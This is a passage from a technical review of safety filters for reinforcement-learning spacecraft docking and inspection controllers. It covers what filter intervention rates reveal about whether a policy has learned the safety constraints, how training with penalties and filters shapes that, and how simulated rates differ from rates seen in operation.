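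This result also weakens the case for drawing conclusions from the intervention rate. Suppose a filter sends "coast" both when the policy asks to coast and when it asks for full thrust. The spacecraft's motion and the reward are the same in both cases. If the filter is certain to run, two policies can therefore perform equally well even though one has no interventions and the other has them on half its steps.

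In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to contests between two robots. They trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policies used the same learned filter in training and in play. In simulation, they had a higher win rate than eight methods that train one policy to be both safe and competitive. Wu and colleagues consider using the same filter at both stages essential because the policy adapts to the game as the filter shapes it.

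#### Faults in the filter

The proof assumes that the filter is perfect, that the spacecraft starts inside the safe set, and that neither the filter nor the dynamics change over time. The filters in the docking study were not perfect. An ASIF with a cautious strengthening function changes many safe commands, the three-dimensional filters may have enforced the wrong speed limit, and one of them was probably broken.

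A filter can also fail because its inputs are wrong. Bolla gave the robot-arm filter slightly inaccurate object positions. On one set of tasks, a median error of about 3 mm removed 70 per cent of the safety gain, partly because the filter wrongly treated a constraint as already broken and so raised no alarm about a new violation. When a filter fails this way, the outcome depends on the policy's commands.

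How much this matters depends on how often the filter is absent or wrong. If it is unavailable for one docking approach in 1,000, the policies trained with the explicit ASIF would be expected to cause about 153 violations over 1,000 approaches, all in the unprotected flight, compared with about one for the violation-penalised policies. If the filter is unavailable only once in a million approaches, the same difference may be acceptable in exchange for more reliable docking.

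#### States with no safe command

A thruster failure or a late correction to the estimated position could leave a deputy with no safe command for the filter to choose. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that the usual rule, which picks the safe command closest to the policy's, is then undefined. Their learned filter instead moves towards the command with the least predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay clear of a protected area after a push. The robot stayed clear in 85 per cent of trials, sometimes by deliberately falling away from the area.

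The quality of the policy can matter more in these cases, especially when the filter chooses among the policy's own proposals. Bolla found that in 43 per cent of the decisions where the robot arm's preferred movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives drawn from the same policy was safe, so the filter had to use simple built-in movements instead.

#### Lost performance

A policy that keeps issuing unsafe commands may complete its task slowly or jerkily even when the filter keeps it safe. In Zhang and colleagues' humanoid tests, a walking policy trained without a filter stayed out of the protected areas in 80 per cent of trials. Adding a conventional barrier filter at its strictest setting raised this to 99.95 per cent but cut the policy's return by 14 per cent. A looser setting achieved 99.7 per cent and cut the return by less than 3 per cent.

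Supporters of permanent filtering can answer that this is a reason to train the policy with the filter, so that it learns to work around the corrections. Zhang and colleagues' results support them. In a simulated driving task, policies that trained through the filter earned an average return of 19.2, while policies that did not learn from the filtered motion earned 9.0 with the filter on. Lost performance is thus a much stronger argument against adding a filter to a policy trained without one than against letting a policy depend on its filter.

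A policy that can fly without a filter has other advantages. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, study a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe choices before the policy makes them. They say a shield can be too restrictive for tasks in which some violations are undesirable but not dangerous, and that a policy without one is easier to analyse formally. They also warn that a policy will rely too much on its shield if designers remove it suddenly, and suggest phasing it out gradually.

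Engineers can therefore reasonably ignore the controller's dependence on the filter if they can show that the filter will be running, correct and able to find a safe command. For a spacecraft, each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and a filter-off test shows what could go wrong if one of them fails.

#### Simulating an outage

An ordinary filter-off test leaves the filter off for the whole flight, which is a harsher failure than most missions would face. In a more realistic test, the engineer starts with the filter on, switches it off at a random moment, and switches it back on some seconds later. The craft is in a state that the filtered system reaches when the filter goes off, and the engineer can measure how long the craft takes to break a constraint and whether the filter can recover it.

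Suppose the filter fails for ten seconds when a deputy is 20 m from the chief and closing at 0.24 m/s. If the policy coasts, the deputy moves 2.4 m closer. If the policy has been commanding full thrust all along and the filter has been blocking it, the deputy speeds up to 1.07 m/s and covers 6.6 m. When the filter returns, the deputy needs another 6.9 m to stop. That would leave the centres of the two craft 6.5 m apart, well inside the 10 m collision distance of the 2023 inspection task. An explicit ASIF might have held both policies to the same speed until the outage, so the difference between them would have shown in the size of the logged corrections but not in their flight paths.

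## How training with a filter changes what a low rate means

A policy that triggers the filter in almost no episodes would rarely break a constraint without it, however it was trained. If the rate is low but not close to zero, the engineer can infer little from it about how often the policy would break a constraint, and no rate shows whether the policy can do its task. In both cases the engineer has to know what the training rewarded, because a low rate is different evidence when the policy lost reward for every intervention than when it had no reason to avoid interventions.

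### What the training records contain

After each training step, the algorithm stores the observation, a command, the reward and a few other values. It later adjusts the network to make well-rewarded commands more likely. Hamilton and colleagues' training setups differ in which command and which reward the algorithm stores. The last two columns of the table give the number of interventions per episode and the share of steps with an intervention, for PPO policies in two-dimensional docking with the filter on.

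| Training arrangement | Command recorded | Reward recorded | Explicit simplex | Implicit simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | the policy's | task reward | 269 (60%) | 191 (30%) |
| Filter, no penalty | the policy's | task reward | 242 (69%) | 137 (28%) |
| Filter, with a penalty | the policy's | task reward minus a charge for each intervention | 1.1 (0.15%) | 108 (18%) |
| Filter, corrected command | the filter's | task reward | 371 (100%) | 456 (65%) |

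Without a filter, the policy experiences the results of its own commands, but it learns a safety rule only if the task reward depends on that rule. The plain docking reward does not depend on the speed limit, so high intervention rates are unsurprising. In the same study's pendulum task, the plain reward does teach the constraint, because an episode ends as soon as the pendulum tilts more than one radian, and each further step would have earned up to 5 points. The PPO policies that trained on this task without a filter had no interventions in 1,000 test episodes and balanced just as well with the filter off. A low intervention rate after plain training is strong evidence that the policy learned the rule, because nothing in the training aimed to lower that rate.

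When a policy trains with a filter but no penalty, its training data leaves out the consequences of unsafe commands. If the filter blocks full thrust, the record pairs that command with the reward for the safe motion the filter produced instead. A low intervention rate then shows only that the filtered flights seldom came near the limit. In the pendulum task, SAC policies trained this way averaged 0.037 interventions per episode, against 0.294 for those trained without a filter. With the filter off, though, the published averages for the filter-trained group match one fall in 1,000 episodes, after about 7 steps, while the other group had none. One fall is too few to rank the groups, but the much lower rate brought no visible gain in unfiltered safety.

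Penalizing each intervention restores some of the missing information, because a blocked command now receives less reward than an allowed one. But the penalty also trains the policy to lower the intervention rate, so the engineer has to find out how the policy achieved a low rate.

### Why the penalty worked behind one filter and not another

With the explicit simplex filter in two dimensions, the penalty cut PPO interventions from 242 to 1.1 per episode. With the implicit simplex filter, it cut them only from 137 to 108, and tests with the filter off showed that those policies still depended on it.

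The published reward suggests an explanation. It subtracts 0.001 for each intervention. A deputy moving at the speed limit 100 m from the chief covers about 0.4 m in a second, and the reward for that progress is 0.005, five times the intervention penalty. The penalty for a step above the speed limit is at least 0.1, which is 100 times as large as the one for an intervention. Hamilton and colleagues write that this larger penalty cannot apply to policies trained with a filter, because the filter allows no violations. But the strongly negative returns of several filtered groups indicate that some filters let violations through. If the simulator also penalized those violations, the policies trained with those filters learned mainly from the larger penalty.

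The data fit this explanation well. The table lists eight of the 14 groups with a working filter. The filter-on return without a penalty shows whether the filter leaked.

| Policies and filter | Filter-on return, no penalty | Interventions per episode, no penalty | Interventions per episode, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, explicit simplex, 2D | −22.5 | 242 | 1.1 |
| PPO, explicit ASIF, 2D | −18.8 | 288 | 199 |
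| PPO, implicit simplex, 3D | −33.3 | 153 | 0.001 |
| SAC, implicit simplex, 3D | −56.7 | 82 | 0.4 |
| PPO, implicit simplex, 2D | 2.0 | 137 | 108 |
| SAC, implicit simplex, 2D | 0.5 | 46 | 43 |
| SAC, explicit ASIF, 2D | −0.1 | 257 | 265 |
| SAC, implicit ASIF, 2D | 0.0 | 337 | 323 |

In the last four groups the filter evidently enforced the speed limit, and the penalty reduced interventions by at most 21 per cent. In all ten groups with a leaky filter, including the six not shown, the reduction was at least 29 per cent, and for the simplex filters it was at least 83 per cent.

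The filters in the three-dimensional simplex groups probably enforced a looser speed limit than the one in the reward. A policy that learned only to avoid interventions would be expected to fly at speeds between the two limits, breaking the stricter one throughout the approach. Yet the penalised PPO policies broke the stricter limit only about once per episode with the filter off, so they had probably learned to respect it from the reward's penalty for violations.

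The drop from 242 to 1.1 is therefore doubtful evidence for penalising interventions. The drop from 137 to 108 is probably closer to the effect of a penalty of 0.001 alone. Hamilton and colleagues used only one penalty size for docking and leave other sizes to future work.

### Many unsafe commands, one safe command

Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that it is the same for every blocked command. For the earlier deputy, 100 m from the chief, the ASIF allows at most 0.021 N of forward thrust. It sends 0.021 N whether the policy commands 0.05 N, 0.2 N or 1 N. The motion and the task reward are the same in all three cases, and a fixed penalty lowers all three rewards equally, so the training data give the policy no reason to prefer 0.05 N to 1 N.

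Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They analyse filters that, like an ASIF, project an unsafe command onto the nearest safe one. Let $u_b$ be a command on the edge of the safe commands and $n$ a direction pointing straight out of the safe region at that point. The filter sends $u_b$ for every command $u_b + \zeta n$ with $\zeta > 0$, and so

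$$
q(x,\, u_b + \zeta n) = q(x,\, u_b) \qquad \text{for all } \zeta > 0,
$$

where $q(x,u)$ is the expected future reward after command $u$ in state $x$. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of $q$, and in this direction the slope is zero.

The policy still gets a learning signal in directions along the edge. With three thrust axes and one active constraint, it loses the signal in one direction out of three, and it can lose more when several constraints apply at once. A simplex filter with one fixed backup command for each state removes the signal in every direction, because it replaces every rejected command with that backup.

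#### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

Engineers can build a projecting filter into training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, as in the docking study, so that the algorithm receives only the results of its commands, or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a small change in the policy's output would change the filtered command. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same best achievable return. For algorithms that draw commands at random and estimate only the value of each state, the training updates are also identical.

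The two approaches differ for deterministic policies. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculated effect of moving straight out of the safe region is exactly zero. When it is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, estimates $q$ from data, and errors in its estimate can leave a slope that happens to help the policy. A perfect critic would leave no such slope.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both approaches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven policies for each setting. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the policy gave clearly worse returns on every task except the pendulum. On the quadrotor, the average return was −66, compared with −49 when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

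#### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is to charge for the size of each correction:

$$
r_{\text{train}} = r - w\,\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{sent}} \rVert^2,
$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the thrust example with $w = 1$, the charge is about 0.0008 for a command of 0.05 N, 0.03 for 0.2 N and 0.96 for 1 N. The reward now rises steadily as the command moves back towards the allowed range.

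When the filter is part of the policy, researchers often add the squared distance as a penalty to the quantity that the policy update minimises. This penalty covers only the current step and has no effect once the command reaches the edge of the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that predicts the sum of future penalties. It can steer the policy away from situations that will need corrections later and move its commands well inside the safe region. For TD3, it worked better than the one-step penalty on three of the four tasks. The one-step penalty did better in the obstacle task, where the best safe command usually lies on the edge. Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long as training with it in the environment.

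Action aliasing also affects how an engineer should read a high rate. Without a penalty, a policy may command far more thrust than the filter allows because the excess never lowered its reward. On the quadrotor task, the filter intervened about 194 times per episode on unpenalised TD3 policies. A penalty reduced this to 46 and improved the average return from −49 to −43. Many of the original interventions were therefore unnecessary for the task.

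### Learning from the corrected command

Recording the command that the filter sent also removes the ambiguity, because the training data then match what the spacecraft did. This worked badly for PPO in almost every experiment by Hamilton and colleagues, although one might expect the policy to copy the filter's corrections. In two-dimensional docking behind the explicit simplex filter, none of the ten policies docked in the final tests, and the filter intervened on nearly every step.

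The same problem appears in the simpler pendulum task. With the filter on, PPO policies trained on corrected commands kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps of every episode. With it off, they lasted 65 steps on average. The filter had intervened on 28 of the 200 steps, or 14 per cent, which is less than the 17 per cent for well-behaved docking policies behind the explicit ASIF. An engineer comparing only these percentages could mistake the pendulum policies for competent ones.

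Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's interventions near the limit kept the policies from exploring other commands. The way PPO learns offers a further explanation. PPO raises the probability of recorded commands that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. If the policy's commands vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, a recorded command $u$ shifts the mean roughly in proportion to

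$$
A\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sigma^2},
$$

where $A$, the advantage, is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The policy's own commands lie close to $\mu$, so each shift is modest. A corrected command can lie far away. Suppose $\mu$ is 3 N, $\sigma$ is 0.5 N, and the filter sends zero thrust with a slightly disappointing result. PPO then moves the mean away from zero, to more than 3 N, although the policy was already asking for too much. PPO caps the size of each update, but the cap does not reverse its direction.

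The logs are consistent with such a drift. The average correction of 12.8 mentioned earlier comes from PPO policies trained on corrected commands behind the two-dimensional explicit simplex filter, and is far beyond what the thrusters could deliver. Behind the three-dimensional version, the average was 19.5. Markgraf and colleagues cite a result by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that points to the same flaw, which is that an unbiased update for a filtered random policy uses the probability of the policy's original command, not of the one the filter sent.

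SAC can use corrected commands more safely, because it can learn a command's value from any accurate record, whether the policy or the filter chose the command. SAC pendulum policies trained on corrected commands averaged 0.003 interventions per episode and balanced equally well with the filter off. But the records contain no unsafe commands, so SAC has to estimate their value without data. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit simplex filter, SAC policies trained on corrected commands still averaged 199 interventions and docked in only 6 per cent of episodes.

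A low intervention rate after training with a filter may mean that the policy has learned to reproduce the filter's commands in the states it visited. The pendulum results show that whether this happens depends heavily on the algorithm, so the engineer cannot assume it without testing the policy with the filter off.

### Low rates from doing little

A policy can also avoid interventions by staying away from the part of the task where they occur. Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO and SAC policies with a penalty and with the three-dimensional implicit simplex filter active. Both groups had very few interventions, 0.001 per episode for PPO and 0.4 for SAC. But the PPO policies docked in 89 per cent of episodes, and the SAC policies in 0.2 per cent.

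The SAC deputies moved towards the chief rather than staying at their starting points. With the filter off, they averaged a return of −2.5 and about 26 violations. Running out of time subtracts 1 from the return and each violation subtracts at least 0.1, so progress towards the chief must have added at least 1.07, the reward for approaching by 85 m. The deputies start about 125 m away on average, so they ended, on average, within about 40 m of the chief and stayed outside the docking radius until time ran out.

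Hamilton and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the reward values, which suited PPO better than SAC. They observe that penalised SAC policies quickly settled on a stable return that did not require docking. The penalty may also have contributed to the failure. Unpenalised SAC policies with the same filter averaged 82 interventions and docked in 5 per cent of episodes, so the penalty removed nearly all the interventions and most of the dockings.

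Markgraf and colleagues found the same risk in experiments with penalties proportional to the correction. The table covers policies trained with the filter as part of the environment. A2C, like PPO, draws its commands at random.

| Task and algorithm | Penalty weight | Interventions per episode, without / with penalty | Return, without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 2.0 | 0.01 / 0 | −11.5 / −45.5 |
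| Building energy, TD3 | 1.0 | 17.2 / 0 | −16.1 / −23.1 |
| Building energy, A2C | 2.0 | 17.5 / 2.2 | −14.1 / −13.4 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 0.5 | 170 / 0.5 | −177.1 / −24.6 |
| Obstacle course, A2C | 2.0 | 57 / 100 | −19.5 / −56.1 |

In the first two rows, the penalised policies triggered no interventions but had worse returns. The penalty itself cannot have lowered those returns in testing, because these policies incurred no penalty. But for A2C on the pendulum, a moderate penalty reduced interventions and greatly improved performance. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 2.0 undid most of that gain, resulting in 39 interventions per episode and a return of −156.

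On the obstacle course, the penalty raised the number of interventions to 100 in every test episode. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the fastest route runs close to the edge of the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance in this task. If a penalised policy has a high intervention rate, a stronger penalty may therefore not lower it.

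### What training with a perfect filter guarantees

These losses raise the question of whether a filter limits what a policy can learn. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. Their theorem shows that the best return with the filter equals the best return of any policy that never leaves the safe set. It also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy's filtered return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return from every safe state, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never leaves the safe set.

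The proof compares the equations that define the best return in each setting. A perfect filter $\phi$ can output every safe command and no others, so for any estimate $V$ of future reward,

$$
\sup_{a}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]
= \sup_{a\ \text{safe}}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big].
$$

Here $s'$ is the next state after the command, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Because of the discount, each equation has only one solution, so the two best returns must be equal.

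Besides the assumptions described earlier, the theorem requires a bounded reward function that stays fixed over time. The assumption that matters most for training is that the filter passes every safe command. A cautious ASIF does not, so a policy trained behind it may learn only the best behaviour that the ASIF allows. The theorem also guarantees convergence with the filter only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee without it. Oh and colleagues' examples include Q-learning with a finite table of states, a much simpler setting than training a neural network to fly a spacecraft.

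In their own experiments, Oh and colleagues used approximate filters on a simulated car. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre to check that the car could reach a known safe state, and it allowed no violations in training across five seeds. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the comparison methods without a filter. The researchers report no intervention counts and no tests of the trained policies with the filter off.

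#### Why the best filtered policy can be unsafe alone

The theorem cannot distinguish between policies that issue different commands but produce the same flight after filtering, and this ambiguity is especially large in docking. The reward encourages progress and discounts the future, which favours flying at the speed limit for most of the approach. At 100 m, a deputy at the limit has to brake with about 0.01 N to slow down as the limit falls. A projecting filter that held the deputy exactly at the limit would apply the same braking thrust whether the policy coasted or commanded full thrust towards the chief. A policy that commanded full thrust all the way could therefore be optimal behind the filter but would crash without it. Its intervention rate would be close to 100 per cent, while an equally good policy that braked by itself would have a rate of zero.

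Penalizing interventions during training can in principle favor a policy that flies safely on its own over one that relies on the filter. For every policy trained with the filter, there is another that directly outputs the commands the filter would have sent. The flight is the same, and if the filter passes its own corrections unchanged, it never intervenes. The penalty therefore doesn't change the best achievable return, but only policies without interventions can earn it. From the same starting states, such a policy would also fly safely without the filter.

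In the pendulum result in the table above, the unpenalised TD3 policies already balanced well with almost no interventions, so a good solution existed that would have incurred almost no penalty. The penalised policies' lower return must therefore have come from the training process. Exploration is one likely cause, since the random noise TD3 adds to commands during training can trigger penalties near the limit even when the policy's own command is safe. The policy may then learn to stay farther from the limit than necessary.

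### Inspection with a filter that acts between commands

The 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues compared policies trained with and without an ASIF and examined the effect of running the filter faster than the policy. The policy issues a new command only every 10 seconds. Its network takes 26 inputs, including the direction of the Sun and of the nearest group of uninspected points, and outputs three thrusts and three torques.

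The task requires a filter that acts more often than the policy, which issues a command every 10 seconds. Full torque speeds up the craft's rotation by one degree per second every second, so a craft starting at rest would reach the limit of two degrees per second after two seconds and be turning at ten degrees per second by the policy's next command. A filter that also acted every 10 seconds would have to reject any torque above a fifth of the maximum. Similarly, ten seconds of full thrust along one axis adds 0.83 m/s, while the speed limit 50 m from the chief is about 0.59 m/s.

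A filter that acts every second can let the craft accelerate for the first second or so and then hold it at the turning limit. During training, the policy receives only the combined result of its command and up to ten corrections, so it could learn to command full torque to get the fastest permitted turn. That would work well behind the same filter but would exceed the turning limit fivefold without it. A policy trained without the filter would have to learn to command much less torque, yet the two policies could rotate the craft in nearly the same way in tests with the filter on.

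The reward subtracts only 0.02 for each metre per second of fuel use. The extra 5 m/s that the filter-trained policies used in the final tests therefore reduced their reward by 0.1, while inspecting the chief could add up to 0.95. This gave the policies little incentive to find a way to fly under the filter that used less fuel.

The reward also includes terms that increase with time spent in the simulation. The policy receives 0.001 per step for the first 3,000 seconds and up to 0.0005 per step for pointing its sensor at the chief. With one command every 10 seconds, a deputy that stayed away from the chief but kept its sensor pointed at it for the full 12,236 seconds could receive about 0.9 from these two terms. Low fuel use and few interventions would then look like good behaviour even if much of the surface remained uninspected. Dunlap and colleagues also measure the share of points inspected,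 and any intervention rate for this task should appear next to that figure.

### Training for flight without the filter

If the policy may have to fly without its filter, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without one and penalising violations. The policy can then reach states beyond the limit and learn that they are penalised. In their study, this approach gave the most consistent results when they tested policies with the filter off. The training requires a simulator because the policy breaks the constraints many times while it learns.

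Where training has to stay safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty. For PPO, this sometimes worked better than penalising violations alone. When tested without the filter, policies trained with the explicit simplex filter and a penalty docked in 89 per cent of episodes in two dimensions, compared with 68 per cent for policies trained with violation penalties alone. In three dimensions, the figures were 93 and 89 per cent. Both groups averaged about one violation per episode. Both filters appear to have let some violations through during training, so violation penalties may also have contributed to the filter-trained policies' success.

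The type of filter also affects whether a policy comes to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues found explicit simplex the most useful for training policies that do not. They reason that a simplex filter intervenes late, so the policy tries a wider range of commands in a wider range of states, while an ASIF keeps the policy away from the limit. PPO policies penalised behind ASIFs reached the chief earlier in training but achieved lower returns with the filter off.

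They also describe, but did not test, a way to teach the policy about unsafe commands without executing them. Each time the filter steps in, the simulator would estimate what the policy's command would have led to and add that estimate to the training data, next to the real result of the backup command. This would give the policy an estimate of the missing consequence, whereas a penalty only marks the command as undesirable. An implicit filter already simulates part of this when it checks the command. The method currently suits algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from commands that were never executed.

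Hamilton and colleagues also cite Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), who report good performance without safety checks after training. Carr and colleagues propose phasing out the shield with the same aim. With any of these methods, the training target should lie some distance inside the limit. A policy that has learned to command exactly the strongest thrust the filter allows can trigger no interventions in a simulator with perfect measurements, but exceed the limit when its speed estimate is slightly too low.

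## Whether simulated rates predict rates in operation

Nearly all the intervention rates discussed so far come from simulations, many of which used the same simple equations of motion as the filter. In orbit, the forces, measurements and thrusters differ somewhat from the model. A simulated rate therefore predicts the rate in operation only if these differences are small or the engineer has allowed for them.

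### What changes between simulation and operation

Most of the differences can push the intervention rate either way.

| What changes | Why the rate may rise | Why the rate may fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Unmodelled forces push the craft towards a limit | Unmodelled forces push it away from the limit |
| Sensor noise | Random errors make a safe state look unsafe | A constant error makes the margin look larger than it is |
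| Delays | The policy reacts late and overshoots | The filter tests an old, safer state, or finds no answer in time |
| Thruster behaviour | Weak braking keeps the craft near the limit for longer | Weak thrust makes a reckless command less effective |
| Control frequency | The policy reacts to more of the noise | A bad command lasts for a shorter time |
| Starting states | The craft starts closer or faster than in simulation | Operators choose easy starts for early flights |
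| The filter's own model | The model underestimates braking, so the filter acts early | The model overestimates braking, so the filter acts too late |

Stephenson and Schaub tested a filter that ignores air drag and the Earth's equatorial bulge in a simulator that includes both, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*. Their policy inspects another craft by choosing a short burn and then a time to drift. The filter changes the burn if the resulting path could ever lead to a collision. In 1,000 cases, it changed 36.7 per cent of the burns, by 0.052 m/s on average, with a maximum burn of 1 m/s. There were no collisions with the filter, compared with collisions in 1 per cent of cases without it, so the filter worked despite ignoring the two forces. It is unclear how many of the interventions those forces caused, because the paper gives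 no rate for the same policy in a simulation without them.

A change in the surroundings had a much larger effect. When Stephenson and Schaub put two craft with this policy around one target, collisions without the filter rose from 1 to 15 per cent of cases. Neither craft received the other's position, and both tended to head for the same well-lit spot. The filter prevented all of these collisions too, but an engineer who had simulated only one craft would have had no basis for predicting how often it would have to intervene with two.

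Delays can affect the filter as well as the policy. If the filter's estimate of the state is one second old, a 12 kg deputy at full thrust is moving 0.083 m/s faster than estimated. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* timed both the fast explicit ASIF and a discrete ASIF, which tests the predicted state at the next time step and needs a slower type of solver. With random commands and a 10-second step, the discrete ASIF typically took about 9 ms on the radiation-tolerant processor, but its longest calculations reached the 60-second cut-off. A deputy coasting at 0.4 m/s travels 24 m in that time.

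How long these calculations took also depended on the controller. The discrete filter never took more than about 62 ms with one learned controller, but it sometimes reached the cut-off with another that had fewer inputs. The paper's explanation is that the solver finishes sooner when the controller's command is already safe. If the flight software passes the command through while the filter is still calculating, the log contains no intervention for that step, so the engineer should log timeouts separately.

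Coarse thrusters can change the size of the corrections without changing how often the filter intervenes. Suppose a deputy is at its speed limit 100 m from the chief, the policy coasts, and an ASIF with $k = 0.1$ commands the 0.01 N of braking needed to follow the falling limit. A simulated thruster delivers this force, but a real one that works in increments of 0.05 N would round it down to zero. About 15 seconds would pass before the command reached 0.025 N and the thruster fired, and by then the deputy would be 0.0125 m/s over the limit. The filter intervenes at every time step in both cases, but only the real craft exceeds the limit.

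Faults can greatly increase how often a filter intervenes. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, trained one policy for position and one for attitude to bring a small satellite to within a metre of a target. Both policies trained with a barrier filter and lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction. In 100 simulated runs with ordinary noise and lag, the filter never changed a command. In another 100 runs, Tammam steadily increased the sensor and actuator noise and lengthened the delays. The filter soon changed the attitude policy's commands on nearly every step and the position policy's on about 75 per cent of steps.

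The satellite still ended those runs about 5 m from its target on average, compared with about 400 m for a controller trained without the filter or a gradual increase in difficulty. Neither the zero rate nor the good performance in normal conditions would have predicted how much the policies would need the filter once the hardware degraded.

The filter recorded no interventions in the normal runs, where the satellite's peak turning rate averaged 4.5 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The filter's limit was 5 degrees per second, so unless the peak rates were very unevenly distributed, some runs exceeded it without an intervention.

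### When the policy and filter share a wrong estimate

A spacecraft often has only one navigation system, which supplies the state estimate to both the policy and the filter. If that estimate is wrong, the policy can break a limit on every step without triggering the filter.

Suppose the navigation system underestimates the deputy's speed by 0.05 m/s. The policy has learned to stay 0.02 m/s below the speed limit, which is 0.405 m/s at 100 m from the chief, so it holds an estimated speed of 0.385 m/s. The filter receives the same estimate, so it passes the command. But the deputy's true speed is 0.435 m/s, which is 0.03 m/s over the limit. If the policy later enters the docking region at an estimated 0.18 m/s, the true speed is 0.23 m/s, which the docking task counts as a crash.

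In symbols, let $x_t$ be the true state and $\hat x_t$ the estimate. The log records

$$
I_t = I(\hat x_t), \qquad\text{while safety depends on}\qquad B(x_t),
$$

where $I$ and $B$ mark interventions and violations, as before. The true state does not appear in the first expression. A growing error can therefore make the flight less safe while the intervention rate stays at zero, because the policy keeps the *estimated* state well inside the safe set.

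Random errors are easier to notice than constant ones because they cause occasional filter interventions that constant errors do not. If the estimated speed jumps up and down by 0.05 m/s, it will sometimes exceed the limit and trigger the filter.

Giving the filter its own speed sensor would expose the problem. In the example, an accurate sensor would show that the deputy was exceeding the limit, and the filter would intervene until the craft slowed down. This improvement in safety would raise the intervention rate from zero. If the craft has only one navigation system, engineers can reconstruct its path after the flight from ground tracking and measurements that arrived later. They can then count violations along that path and should report the count next to the intervention rate.

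### The quadrotor experiments

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* took learned inspection beyond pure simulation by using quadrotors, small four-rotor drones, in place of spacecraft. The experimenters simulated a deputy's flight around a chief, and a quadrotor followed a scaled-down version of the path inside a cage while cameras tracked its actual position.

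The experimenters trained 20 policies and chose four. The reward depended only on the number of points inspected and the fuel used, not on safety, and no filter was used in training. Some policies received only the deputy's position and velocity. Others also received the number of points inspected, the Sun's angle and the direction of the nearest uninspected points. In the tests, an ASIF enforced the distance and speed limits of the 2023 inspection task. A second filter, designed for quadrotors, kept the drone away from the walls.

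The experimenters first ran all six configurations with simulated states. The quadrotor followed the resulting path, but the controller and filter received no information about its actual position. They then repeated the first three configurations using the quadrotor's measured state as input.

| Run | Controller | ASIF | With simulated states | With measured states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned, position and velocity only | off | circled the chief and inspected almost all points | chattering thrust; drifted towards a wall |
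| 2 | hand-designed, aimed at the chief | on | simulated craft stayed 10 m away; quadrotor entered the unsafe set | both entered the unsafe set, then settled near the 10 m boundary |
| 3 | same policy as run 1 | on | frequent speed corrections; some points missed | similar to run 1 |
| 4 | learned, with the extra inputs | off | flew a larger, slower orbit that followed the Sun | not repeated |
| 5 | best policy with position and velocity only | on | flew a more complex path | not repeated |
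| 6 | best policy with the extra inputs | on | flew a more complex path | not repeated |

Runs 1 and 3 come closest to a filter-off test, because they used the same policy from the same starting state. In run 3, with the filter on, frequent corrections for speed moved the deputy into a slightly smaller orbit. The deputy used 10 m/s less velocity change than in run 1 but did not inspect every point, so the lower fuel use is not clear evidence of a better flight.

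The control frequency also differed. In training, the policies issued one command every 10 seconds (0.1 Hz), but in the laboratory they and the filter ran at 2.5 to 5 Hz in spacecraft time. A single command at full thrust along one axis could change the speed by 0.83 m/s in training, but by only 0.017 m/s at 5 Hz before the next command arrived. More frequent commands can prevent a large overshoot, but they also give the policy 25 to 50 times as many chances to react to noise.

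In run 1 with measured states, noise made the thrust chatter as the policy tried to correct small errors in position and speed. After one orbit the deputy left its expected path, and the quadrotor flew towards the wall until the laboratory's own filter stopped it. Run 3 ended in much the same way. No spacecraft would meet such a wall, and according to the paper, a smaller scale model of the flight would have avoided these last interventions. An engineer should exclude them from the spacecraft's intervention rate.

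The scaling also exaggerated some errors. In runs 1 to 3, distances in the spacecraft's frame were 65 times as large as in the laboratory, and times were 10 times as long. Speeds were therefore 6.5 times as large, so a quadrotor wobble of 1 cm/s would look like a spacecraft error of 6.5 cm/s. That is large compared with the deputy's speed limit, which was 30 cm/s at its starting point about 48 m from the chief. Spacecraft sensors might produce much less chattering, or a different kind.

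Run 2 shows most directly how a filter can fail to protect the physical craft. To test the filter, the experimenters designed a controller to fly into the chief instead of using a learned one. With simulated states, the filter kept the simulated deputy 10 m away, but the quadrotor strayed across the boundary. The filter could not correct this because it never received the quadrotor's position. With measured states, it did receive the position, but disturbances still pushed the craft across. The filter then held the craft near the boundary and prevented it from flying on to the centre. The paper suggests a *robust* barrier filter, which allows for disturbances in advance but, like a buffer, would probably add interventions.

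All nine runs used the same starting state, and only four combined a learned policy with the ASIF. The paper identifies several ways a rate could change, but it reports no intervention counts or corresponding rates from a simulator and a quadrotor, so it gives no estimate of how much a rate would change.

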